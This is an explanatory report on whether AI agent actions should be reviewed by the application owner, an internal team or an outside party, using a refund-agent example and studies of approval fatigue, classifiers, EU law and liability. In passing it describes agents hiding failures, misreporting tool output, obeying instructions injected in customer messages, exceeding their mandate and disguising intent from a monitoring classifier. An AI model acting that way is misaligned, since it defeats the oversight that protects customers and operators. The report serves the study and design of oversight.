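# Who should review the actions of AI agents: the application owner, an internal team or an outside party

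## Agent actions, moments of review and the three kinds of reviewer

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions through software tools, often many in a row. Companies use agents to write and run code, answer customers, update records and move money. Agents make mistakes, and attackers can trick them, so many organisations have a person check some of what an agent does. That person may work in the department that runs the agent, in a separate team of the same organisation, or for another organisation. The choice affects how well the reviewer knows the work, which records they may open, and who can pressure them to let something pass.

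A hypothetical retailer has a customer-service agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds. An action is one step by an agent that affects something outside the model, such as paying a refund, running a command or emailing a customer. Looking up an order isn't an action because it changes nothing, but a reviewer still wants to know about it because it shows what information the agent had when it paid the refund. The transcript records the whole session: the instructions, the data the agent read, the actions it took and their results.

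IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for businesses from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, notes that there is no consensus on the definition of "agent" but lists common features: agents plan and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. (IMDA issued the framework in January and updated it on 20 May, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).) *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) divides the system into four parts: the model, the environment it acts on, the user or institution that delegates authority to it, and the "harness", meaning the surrounding software that supplies tools, holds credentials and imposes approval steps. This division is useful to a reviewer because a bad refund may not be the model's fault;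 the harness may have given the agent permission to pay more than anyone intended.

### Why the final message is not enough

Suppose a customer writes that a parcel never arrived. The agent issues a refund, then replies politely that the money is on its way. Someone who reads only the reply would find nothing wrong. The transcript might show that the agent never opened the delivery record, or that the customer's message contained a sentence disguised as an instruction from the retailer and the agent obeyed it.

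Even the transcript is incomplete. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the outside world. An agent may end a session by saying it has booked a flight when the booking database holds no reservation. The guide's sample test for a refund agent therefore checks both. It checks the tool calls to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the refund to 100 or less, and it separately checks that the refund's status is "processed". For the retailer, checking the outcome means opening the payment ledger, where a double payment would also show up.

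*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on decades of automation research, argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors. Agents can delete files silently, misrepresent what a tool returned, or write reports that conceal a failure. They can also produce written reasoning that does not match what drove their actions, so a reviewer should not take the reasoning in a transcript as a full explanation. Giving the reviewer everything often fails too, according to the paper, because the material is long and dense and arrives faster than a person can read it. How much of it a reviewer can use depends on when the review happens.

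### Five moments of review

The research firm Gartner names four moments for review in guidance that ITmedia (2026) published in Japanese: before an action, during the task when the agent is unsure, before an output goes out, and afterwards on a sample of finished cases. Investigation after an incident is a fifth. For the refund agent, these five moments would look roughly like this.

| Moment | What the reviewer sees | Time available |
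|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | A short request with the customer's claim, the order, the amount and the agent's reason | Seconds or minutes, while the customer waits |
| Pause when the agent is unsure | The agent's question and its work so far | Minutes, or hours if the customer accepts a delay |
| Check before output goes out | The finished reply, and the steps behind it if the software attaches them | As long as the retailer can hold the reply |
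| Later sampling | The whole transcript and the payment record | Hours or days |
| Investigation after an incident | Many transcripts, payment records, complaints and the agent's settings at the time | Days or weeks |

Prior approval is review that must end before the action takes effect. Only this arrangement can stop every bad payment, at least in principle, but each action has to wait for a person's attention. Gartner would keep it for actions where a mistake would do more harm than the delay. IMDA suggests it for high-stakes actions, irreversible ones (including payments and sent messages) and behaviour that is unusual for the agent. IMDA also wants the request to be short and clear, since few people can make sense of a raw log in the time they have. But if the agent writes the summary, it will probably leave out whatever it overlooked. The retailer would do better to fill in the delivery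 status directly from the courier's record.

A pause depends on the agent or its software registering uncertainty, so a mistake made with confidence doesn't trigger one. Gartner suggests also sending certain subjects, such as complaints and legal matters, to a person regardless of the agent's confidence, along with any attempt by the agent to exceed its permissions.

Checking output before release works well for an agent that produces documents. It works less well for the refund agent, because the payment may already have gone out by the time someone reads the reply. Holding the reply then protects the customer from a badly worded email but doesn't recover the payment.

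Later review covers all the actions already taken, a sample of them, or only those that carry a flag. A flag is a mark that a rule, a classifier or a person sets to send an action to a reviewer. With no customer waiting, the reviewer can read the full transcript against the ledger and notice that the agent has slowly become more generous, which wouldn't be visible in a single refund. The refund has already been paid by then, although the retailer may recover it or tighten the rule for the next one. Flags are needed as well as small random samples because such samples miss most rare events.

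An investigation starts from known harm, such as a bank's report that forty refunds went to one account. The reviewer has time, but only the records the retailer kept. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *LAAF*, a review of research on accountability for language-model applications, that providers update models after release and businesses change their prompts, so the system an inspector examines may differ from the one that ran a week earlier. The retailer therefore needs to store the model version and prompts used with each transcript.

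### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal with too little checking. IMDA warns that it grows when a system has performed reliably in the past, so reviewers tend to check a good agent less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues connect it with anchoring, in which people agree more readily with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An approval request shows the reviewer the agent's decision first, for example a proposed refund with a reason and an approval button.

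Approval fatigue is related to automation bias but has a different cause. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how programmers who use the company's coding agent stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough clicks on "approve". Fatigue develops over a long queue, whereas automation bias can affect a fresh reviewer on the first case of the morning. Fewer requests should therefore reduce fatigue but may not reduce the bias, which might respond better to a screen that shows the order record before the agent's proposal. For both problems, IMDA suggests training reviewers to recognise typical agent failures and auditing their approvals from time to time.

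### What classifiers leave for people

Software now does many of the first-pass checks that users of coding agents used to do. It is usually a classifier, here a model that decides whether a proposed action may go ahead. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, a restricted space where the agent needs no permission. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, each of the 720 actions would have interrupted someone.

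Other vendors have made similar changes. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* reports that the classifier in the coding tool Cursor blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that Auto-review interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of conversations. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced a similar default for most individual and team plans in August, and an October update extended it to most Claude apps. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

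These are the vendors' own figures, and the detailed ones concern coding agents. Every refund moves real money, so a refund agent can't issue them in a sandbox, and a larger share of its actions may need a decision from a person or an automated reviewer. Still, the retailer probably wouldn't pay a person to approve every small refund if a rule or classifier could sort them first.

People still have to deal with actions that the classifier blocks and the agent cannot work around. Other actions go to a person by policy. Codex, for example, still sends the user any request to operate a new application on the computer, according to OpenAI's documentation, and Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. Somebody also has to look for bad actions that the classifier let through. The catch rate, for software and human reviewers alike, is the share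 of bad actions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer stops or reports. Trębacz and colleagues put their classifier's catch rate at 90.3% on synthetic cases in which the agent went further than the user had asked, for instance by weakening security settings. They also caution that the classifier does not check what happens inside the sandbox, and that a model hiding its intent could write a request that looks harmless. The retailer has to weigh these misses against false alarms, which are harmless actions that a reviewer flags or stops. It also has to decide who should handle the blocked actions, the reserved ones and the search for misses.

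### Owner, internal team, outside party

In this report, "application owner" means the people who build, run or use the application and whose goals the agent serves. "The owner" can ordinarily mean at least three parties, so advice that leaves the term undefined is hard to apply.

One party is the user who clicks "approve". With a coding agent, this is typically the programmer who gave the agent its task. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the programmer must pursue that task and supervise the agent at the same time. Another party is the product team, which IMDA makes responsible for designing the agent, testing it before launch and monitoring it afterwards. The third is the deploying business, which puts the agent to work, sets the policy and decides who may overrule the agent. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish these parties by the records each can produce: the application's developer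 has its logs and design decisions, the business has its policies and audit trails, and the professional who signs off has the review records.

If "owner" meant the retailer's whole company, the company's risk team would be part of the owner and could not be compared with it as a separate reviewer. The term therefore covers only the people whose work the agent does or who built it, which here means the customer-service department and the product team. Customers are also users, since they type messages to the agent, but asking them to approve their own refunds would be no check. Zhu and Cai allow for this by distinguishing the party that delegates authority, the operator who approves on its behalf, and the people whom the action affects.

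A dedicated internal team works for the same organisation as the people who build or run the application, but is separate from them. An outside party is a reviewer from another organisation, such as a contractor, an auditor or an independent evaluator. The usual reason to choose a reviewer other than the owner is independence, which means freedom from pressure over pay, career, appointment or reporting by the people whose agent is under review. Independence is a matter of degree, since a risk team has the same employer as the product team and a contractor may want its contract renewed.

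Whether a reviewer is internal also depends on who employs the reviewer and whose agent is under review. Chaturvedi and colleagues list the model provider, the company that supplies the underlying language model, as an internal actor, alongside the application's developer and the deploying business. That is reasonable for the whole chain that produces the agent's behaviour, but to the retailer, the provider is another company. The provider's safety staff are a dedicated internal team when they review the provider's own agents, and an outside party when they review a session in which the retailer's agent paid a refund. An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company, with access to some of its systems and staff, but is still an outside party because the company is not their employer.

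The retailer has three possible reviewers. The customer-service manager represents the application owner. She runs the department that the agent serves and knows the refund policy and its unwritten exceptions. The dedicated internal team would be the retailer's risk team, which already investigates fraud and payment errors elsewhere in the company. The outside party would be a contracted firm that reviews agents for several clients and sees only the transcripts and payment records that the retailer agrees to share.

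## What the reviewer must be able to do, and who answers for the result

The retailer should write the reviewer's job description before it picks a reviewer. If it picks the person first, the job tends to shrink to what that person already has the time and system access to do. A first draft for the refund agent might read: "Decide every refund above 200 euros before payment. Confirm that the order exists, that the courier's record fits the customer's account and that nobody has already refunded the same parcel." This draft rules out some candidates. An outside firm that sees only transcripts and payment records can't check the courier's record, and a manager who spends her afternoons in meetings can't decide refunds while customers wait.

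The description also has to cover what the employer will give the reviewer, mainly competence, information, time, authority to refuse and protection from penalty for refusing. Nobody can tell from the approval log whether one of these is missing, because the log will show a name and a time beside every refund either way.

### Sign-offs that check very little

A reviewer must understand both the cases under review and the ways agents fail. Suppose an agent recommends paying 240 euros for a broken coffee machine, and the claim includes a polite message and a photograph of a cracked water tank. A temporary worker reads the case and approves it, but a colleague with two years in the department would have recognised the photograph from three earlier claims. The reviewer also has to know, for instance, that a sentence hidden in a customer's message can steer an agent. The customer-service manager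 probably knows refunds better than she knows agents, so the job description should list the training that comes with the post.

A reviewer who sees only "parcel lost, customer verified, refund 240 euros" approves the refund, because the approval screen doesn't show that the courier's record holds a signature from the customer's address. This lack of information differs from automation bias, which *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of relying on automated advice, divides into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, people follow the system without consulting contrary evidence that they could easily have reached. A reviewer who could have opened the courier's record with one click, but didn't, shows this form. In the strong form, people know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. A reviewer who read the signature and still approved the refund because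 the agent recommended it shows this form. Putting the record on the screen supplies the missing information and probably reduces weak bias, but it won't do much for a reviewer who trusts the agent over the signature.

The retailer can work out in advance how much time each review will get. A reviewer who must clear 400 requests in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, without breaks. If it takes four minutes to open the order, the courier's record and the payment history, the same 400 requests take almost 27 hours. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a commentary, describes how scarce time and productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance, until relying on the machine becomes the rational way to do the job. To allow four minutes for each check, the retailer would have to raise the threshold so that fewer requests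 reach a person, or hire more reviewers.

A reviewer lacks authority if the cases she rejects go to a supervisor who releases them to meet a response-time target. She also lacks it if she can refuse one refund but can't pause the agent after watching it make the same mistake in five others. Authority depends partly on software permissions. The reviewer needs an account that can block a payment and suspend the agent, and nobody on the product team should be able to undo either step without leaving a record.

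Protection from penalty is easy to overlook, but a reviewer needs it because the pressure on her is uneven. If she refuses a legitimate refund, the customer complains and her name is on the case, but if she approves a fraudulent one, the money is counted among the month's losses and probably nobody asks about it. She therefore learns to approve. The job description should state that a refusal on reasonable evidence won't count against her, even if the refund turns out to be proper. The retailer can still guard against needless refusals by counting false alarms as well as misses and discussing both with her.

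### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this list a legal requirement for high-risk systems. As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for one of eight areas in the Act's Annex III, such as education or the administration of justice. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but they aren't necessarily high-risk.

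Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This includes the ability to disregard, override or reverse the system's output and to halt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, according to the European Commission's online copy of the legal text, *Article 14*. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The law explicitly requires competence and authority, and the design duties should secure some of the information reviewers need. Neither article mentions time or protection from penalty. "Support" could cover both, but a deployer that wants its reviewers to have them should put them in writing rather than rely on that reading.

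Firms may treat the duty as paperwork. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams point to an organisation chart and assume it proves oversight. A chart names the reviewer and her manager, but it can't show whether she has 72 seconds or four minutes for each case.

The Act leaves deployers largely free to choose between the application owner, an internal team and an outside party. Article 26(3), which activeMind.legal's *Article 26* reproduces, preserves their freedom to organise their own resources for oversight. The two articles come closest to prescribing who reviews in Article 14(5), which sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of camera footage. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent, trained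 and authorised people have separately verified it. Recital 73, an explanatory passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that the two may come from one or more entities and may include the person operating the system. Two people with the same employer could therefore satisfy the rule if each checks separately. The text that Mishcon de Reya gives also exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

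These high-risk duties don't apply yet because EU legislators postponed them in mid-2026. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, which covers AI in regulated products. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, has the same sentence as before on the deployer's duty regarding competence, training, authority and support.

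The retailer's agent would probably stay outside the high-risk rules even after those dates. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) place a customer-service agent that processes refunds under the Act's transparency duties and data-protection law. Such an agent becomes high-risk if the retailer integrates it into credit or insurance decisions, so one that also decided who may pay in instalments could count as high-risk. They add that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

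Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions include explicit consent and decisions necessary for a contract, but in those two cases the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Under 2018 guidelines from European data-protection regulators, human involvement must be meaningful, so someone with the authority and competence to change the decision has to consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the machine's result without any influence on it, the decision still counts as purely automated.

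Nannini and colleagues cite Article 22 for hiring agents but not for refund agents. Refusing a 30-euro refund would probably not have a similarly significant effect, though permanently barring a customer for suspected fraud might come closer. Other laws require some firms to hire outside auditors, and sharing transcripts brings data-protection duties, but neither those laws nor those duties define what the person at the approval screen must be able to do.

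### Guidance from Singapore

For banks and insurers in Singapore, the relevant text is the draft Guidelines on AI Risk Management, which the financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published in November 2025 and opened to comments until 31 January 2026. The draft covers AI agents and would make boards and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk. Firms would judge how much each use of AI matters by its impact, its complexity and their reliance on it, and set controls, including human oversight, in proportion. MAS proposed a twelve-month transition period after it issues the final guidelines. A bank should confirm with MAS which version is in force before relying on the draft's wording.

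A reviewer can't build her own stop button, so part of her job description amounts to demands on other people. Researchers, companies and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 to discuss AI safety set out how the developers and deployers of agents could divide that work:

| Matter | Developer of the agent | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Builds the review screens and a way for the agent to pause and ask | Chooses the kinds of oversight and adjusts them to the risk, complexity and reversibility of each action |
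| Stopping | Builds a shutdown mechanism outside the agent's own reasoning, where the agent can't tamper with it | Decides how serious a problem must be before someone intervenes |
| Explanation | Presents the agent's plan and tool use in a form that a reviewer can understand | Decides which consequential decisions the software should bring to a person's attention |

They left some duties to be shared. If an agent delegates to other agents, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep the oversight coherent. Whoever controls the environment where an agent acts must reverse the agent's effects where necessary, as well as stop it. For the retailer, this means the product team or its supplier builds the refund screen, and customer service sets the threshold of 200 euros. The retailer recovers a wrong payment through its own payment system, even if the supplier's software caused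 it. An agent's record can also justify fewer approvals over time, so the job description needs a date for reviewing that record again.

### Reviewing, owning the decision and paying for it

Three parties can share responsibility for one bad refund. The reviewer approved it. An executive, such as the head of customer service, is responsible for the decision to let the agent issue refunds, the threshold above which a refund needs review, and the number of reviewers. The company is liable and has to compensate the customer or pay a fine. A policy such as "a human approves all large refunds" covers only the reviewer's responsibility.

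If the reviewer passes a forged claim after 72 seconds, the mistake is partly hers, but the head of customer service decided that 72 seconds was enough. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, another commentary, places accountability on the executives and technologists who run the automated system and design the human review. With agents, it can be hard to establish who decided what, which Gardhouse and colleagues call the "many hands" problem. Responsibility is split among the model provider, the provider of the finished system and the deployer, and agents widen the existing gaps in what each knows.

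Companies have tried to shift responsibility for customers' losses onto the system itself. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal decided one such case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The actual policy, on a page the answer linked to, ruled out applications after travel. An employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

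Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he rejected the argument. He held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

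The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. The airline's chatbot only gave information, whereas the retailer's agent moves money. No software supplier took part in the case, so it doesn't settle whether the airline could have recovered its loss from one. Still, under the tribunal's reasoning, a retailer would struggle to avoid a customer's claim by blaming the supplier's agent, since the customer dealt with the retailer. A contract can oblige the supplier to repay some losses, but that only divides the cost between the two companies. Hiring an outside reviewer would probably work the same way. The reviewer might owe the retailer something for a bad review, but the customer's claim would still be against the retailer.

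### The reviewer as a "liability sponge"

A company can shift responsibility to an employee more easily than to a supplier. Critics use "liability sponge" for a person whose main function is to take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses a related term, "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

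In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety operator behind the wheel was looking at her phone. Federal investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and its lack of measures against complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She could have watched the road, so she wasn't simply taking the blame for something outside her control. But inattention was a predictable result of watching a machine that usually drives well, and Uber had more power than she did to plan for it.

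Suppose the retailer sent forty refunds to one bank account, and three reviewers approved them in separate sessions. The screen showed one claim at a time and no account number, so none of the reviewers could have noticed that the refunds went to the same account. If the inquiry stops once it finds their names in the log, the people who designed the screen never have to answer for it.

Some critics go further and object to human-oversight policies themselves, at least for the algorithms that governments use. Public bodies often adopt a tool with known errors and biases on the condition that an official oversees it. The critics argue that people generally can't do what these policies expect, because they accept bad advice, override good advice and don't reliably correct a tool's biases. In the critics' view, the policies also do harm, because the promise of oversight makes a faulty tool look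 acceptable and lets the agency and its vendor blame the official when something goes wrong. The critics would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption.

This critique applies only in part to the retailer. It is strongest where the tool makes a prediction about a person, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, because the official can't look up the answer. A refund reviewer often can, for example by checking whether the courier has a signature, and this depends less on her judgement than second-guessing a forecast would. The demand for evidence still holds, and the retailer can meet it by putting harmless imitations of bad refunds in the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

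The sponge objection needs a different answer, matching blame to control. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* plausibly associates the weak form with negligence, since the operator had contrary evidence within easy reach. By the same reasoning, a reviewer whose screen showed no such evidence wasn't negligent. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), trace over-reliance to users, technical design and organisations, so an inquiry that examines only the reviewer is likely to miss causes. The retailer could state in the job description that the reviewer answers for the listed checks whenever she had the records and time to make them, and that the head of customer service answers for the list, the records and the time.

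Freeing reviewers from all responsibility may make them less careful, because there is some evidence that people check more thoroughly when they have to answer for their accuracy.

### Experiments on accountability

Much of that evidence comes from simulated flying. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Some of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, against 0.18 for students who had worked without it throughout. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. The aid still improved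 performance overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, which helps explain why people come to rely on such aids.

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports a separate experiment on whether accountability reduces these errors. Students again did a simulated flight task with an imperfect aid. The researchers told different groups that they would have to answer for their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, the speed of their responses or their tracking. A comparison group had no such obligation. Students who answered for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. This result doesn't support making reviewers answer for the length of the queue.

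Other experiments on accountability gave mixed results. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but accountability removed the difference. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to describe themselves that way.

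*Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with AI recommendations, compared a message about responsibility with a warning about system errors. In the first task, participants told they were responsible clicked an average of 14.5 times in one set of detailed pages, compared with 12.5 for the control group and 22.1 for the group warned about errors. The group warned about errors spent less time on the overview above those pages, 121 seconds compared with 234 for the control group. Individuals varied widely within each group of about 30, so these averages are only suggestive. But the retailer might gain more by showing reviewers last month's bad refunds than by reminding them that they are responsible.

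In a thesis at Arizona State University, Wilkins raises a further doubt about the earlier accountability studies because they had an authority figure present. A refund reviewer may work through the queue at home with nobody watching.

The flight task was also easier to check than an agent's work. Skitka gave students gauges that were always correct, on the same screen as the aid, and the trials took little more than an hour. A refund reviewer may face the same queue for months, with incomplete records and some customers trying to deceive both her and the agent. The students responded to events themselves, whereas she approves an action that the agent has already chosen. The 2000 experiment therefore moderately supports one line of the job description, that the reviewer should expect questions about the accuracy of her decisions. It didn't compare reviewers with different employers, so it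 doesn't show whether the retailer's reviewer should come from customer service, the risk team or an outside firm.

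## Review by the application owner

The customer-service manager knows things about a refund that the records don't show. Suppose the agent proposes to refund 240 euros for a coffee machine that the courier recorded as delivered on Tuesday. She remembers that the courier's scanners failed in that district that day, so the delivery record is unreliable. She also knows roughly how much losing this customer would cost. She can decide in a minute, whereas a reviewer elsewhere would probably have to write to her and wait for a reply.

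She also knows what she asked the agent to do, which software often misjudges. Anthropic tested the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. If the manager tells the refund agent to "sort out the coffee-machine complaints" and it starts refunding everybody, she knows that she meant replacements.

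Developers mostly intervene when a coding agent departs from what they wanted. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 65% stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked for. Only 34% did so because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may be rarer, but the answers are consistent with owners noticing departures from their own intentions more readily than they notice security problems.

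### Haste, a stake in the result and gaps in security knowledge

The manager also has reasons to approve too much. Her department looks better when complaints close quickly, and a refund closes a complaint. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people not oversee agents whose output benefits them, because the benefit discourages them from intervening. A retailer that followed this strictly couldn't use the manager as a reviewer at all. Under a looser reading, she could still review the agent but not make the decisions where her interest is strongest, such as whether it may give refunds more freely in the week before her annual targets are due.

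Even people who know the risks sometimes rush their reviews. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver something said they read none of the agent's work and shipped it once it passed a test. Because these are self-reports, carelessness is probably more common than the figures suggest.

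People who review some of an agent's work carefully may not review the rest as carefully. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action, such as running privileged commands or reading files that contain passwords, without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one of these kinds without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of these approvals were surely reasonable, since a familiar, low-risk action doesn't need much study. But the retailer shouldn't assume that a manager who carefully edits every outgoing email will review a payment request as carefully.

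Many owners also lack the training to see what an approval permits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. According to the study, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The manager might likewise approve a change to a customer's email address before a refund, which a fraud specialist would recognise as a common step in taking over an account.

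Telling her about such cases may not be enough. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey doesn't establish whether the knowledge or the habit came first, and only 46 respondents knew of no problems. Still, it gives the retailer reason to doubt that a security briefing alone will change how closely she reviews actions before approving them.

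### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Alongside its August 2026 announcement about auto mode, Anthropic published a direct comparison between human approval and its classifier. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment created only for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

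Of the 1,053 commands, the testers caught 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest of this table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, the pair would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 937, so testers would have caught only six, or about 5%, of the 116 it allowed. This is discouraging for a company that wants an owner to catch what the classifier misses. An owner who saw only a few selected actions a day might do better, but the experiment didn't test this.

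Approval fatigue probably explains some of the poor result. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for example by clicking faster. Fatigue also can't be the whole explanation. Even early in the session, testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands, so shorter queues alone would leave most of the problem in place.

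The catch rates are also hard to interpret without false alarm rates, because a reviewer who refuses every action catches all the bad ones. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the classifier had a false alarm rate of 0.4%. Anthropic published no false alarm rate for the testers.

The 13.6% catch rate comes from testers who weren't working on their own projects, so it shouldn't be read as the rate for application owners. The testers had nothing to lose and little of the knowledge that makes an owner's review useful. A developer whose own database was about to be deleted might check more carefully. But the test may also have been easier than ordinary work, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the command was clearly dangerous, while real bad actions often look like sensible problem-solving. The experiment doesn't show which of these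 differences matters more.

Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it benefits when customers let Claude Code run for longer. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which helps a little, but no independent group has repeated the comparison with owners and their own work. The comparison is also with typical behaviour, and Anthropic's earlier post conceded that someone who carefully approves every action by hand would arguably be worse off switching. Before the company published the data, Anthropic's Cat Wu said that the main risks were far lower than with "the average human reviewer", according to the software blogger Willison.

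### Approvals in real sessions

Unlike the experiment, Anthropic's usage data come from people doing their own work. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of prompts if one in 200 were harmful.

The settings users choose are more revealing. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's data from February, even new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users grant it more freedom. In a large share of sessions, then, the owner is nominally the reviewer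 but does not approve the agent's actions before they run.

Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Under manual approval, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% under auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

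These percentages describe flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in ordinary sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and verifies each call by hand. If many users do the same, the manual sessions include more work that could cause serious harm, and they would look worse even if manual review were just as good. The result is consistent with weak human approval but can't establish it.

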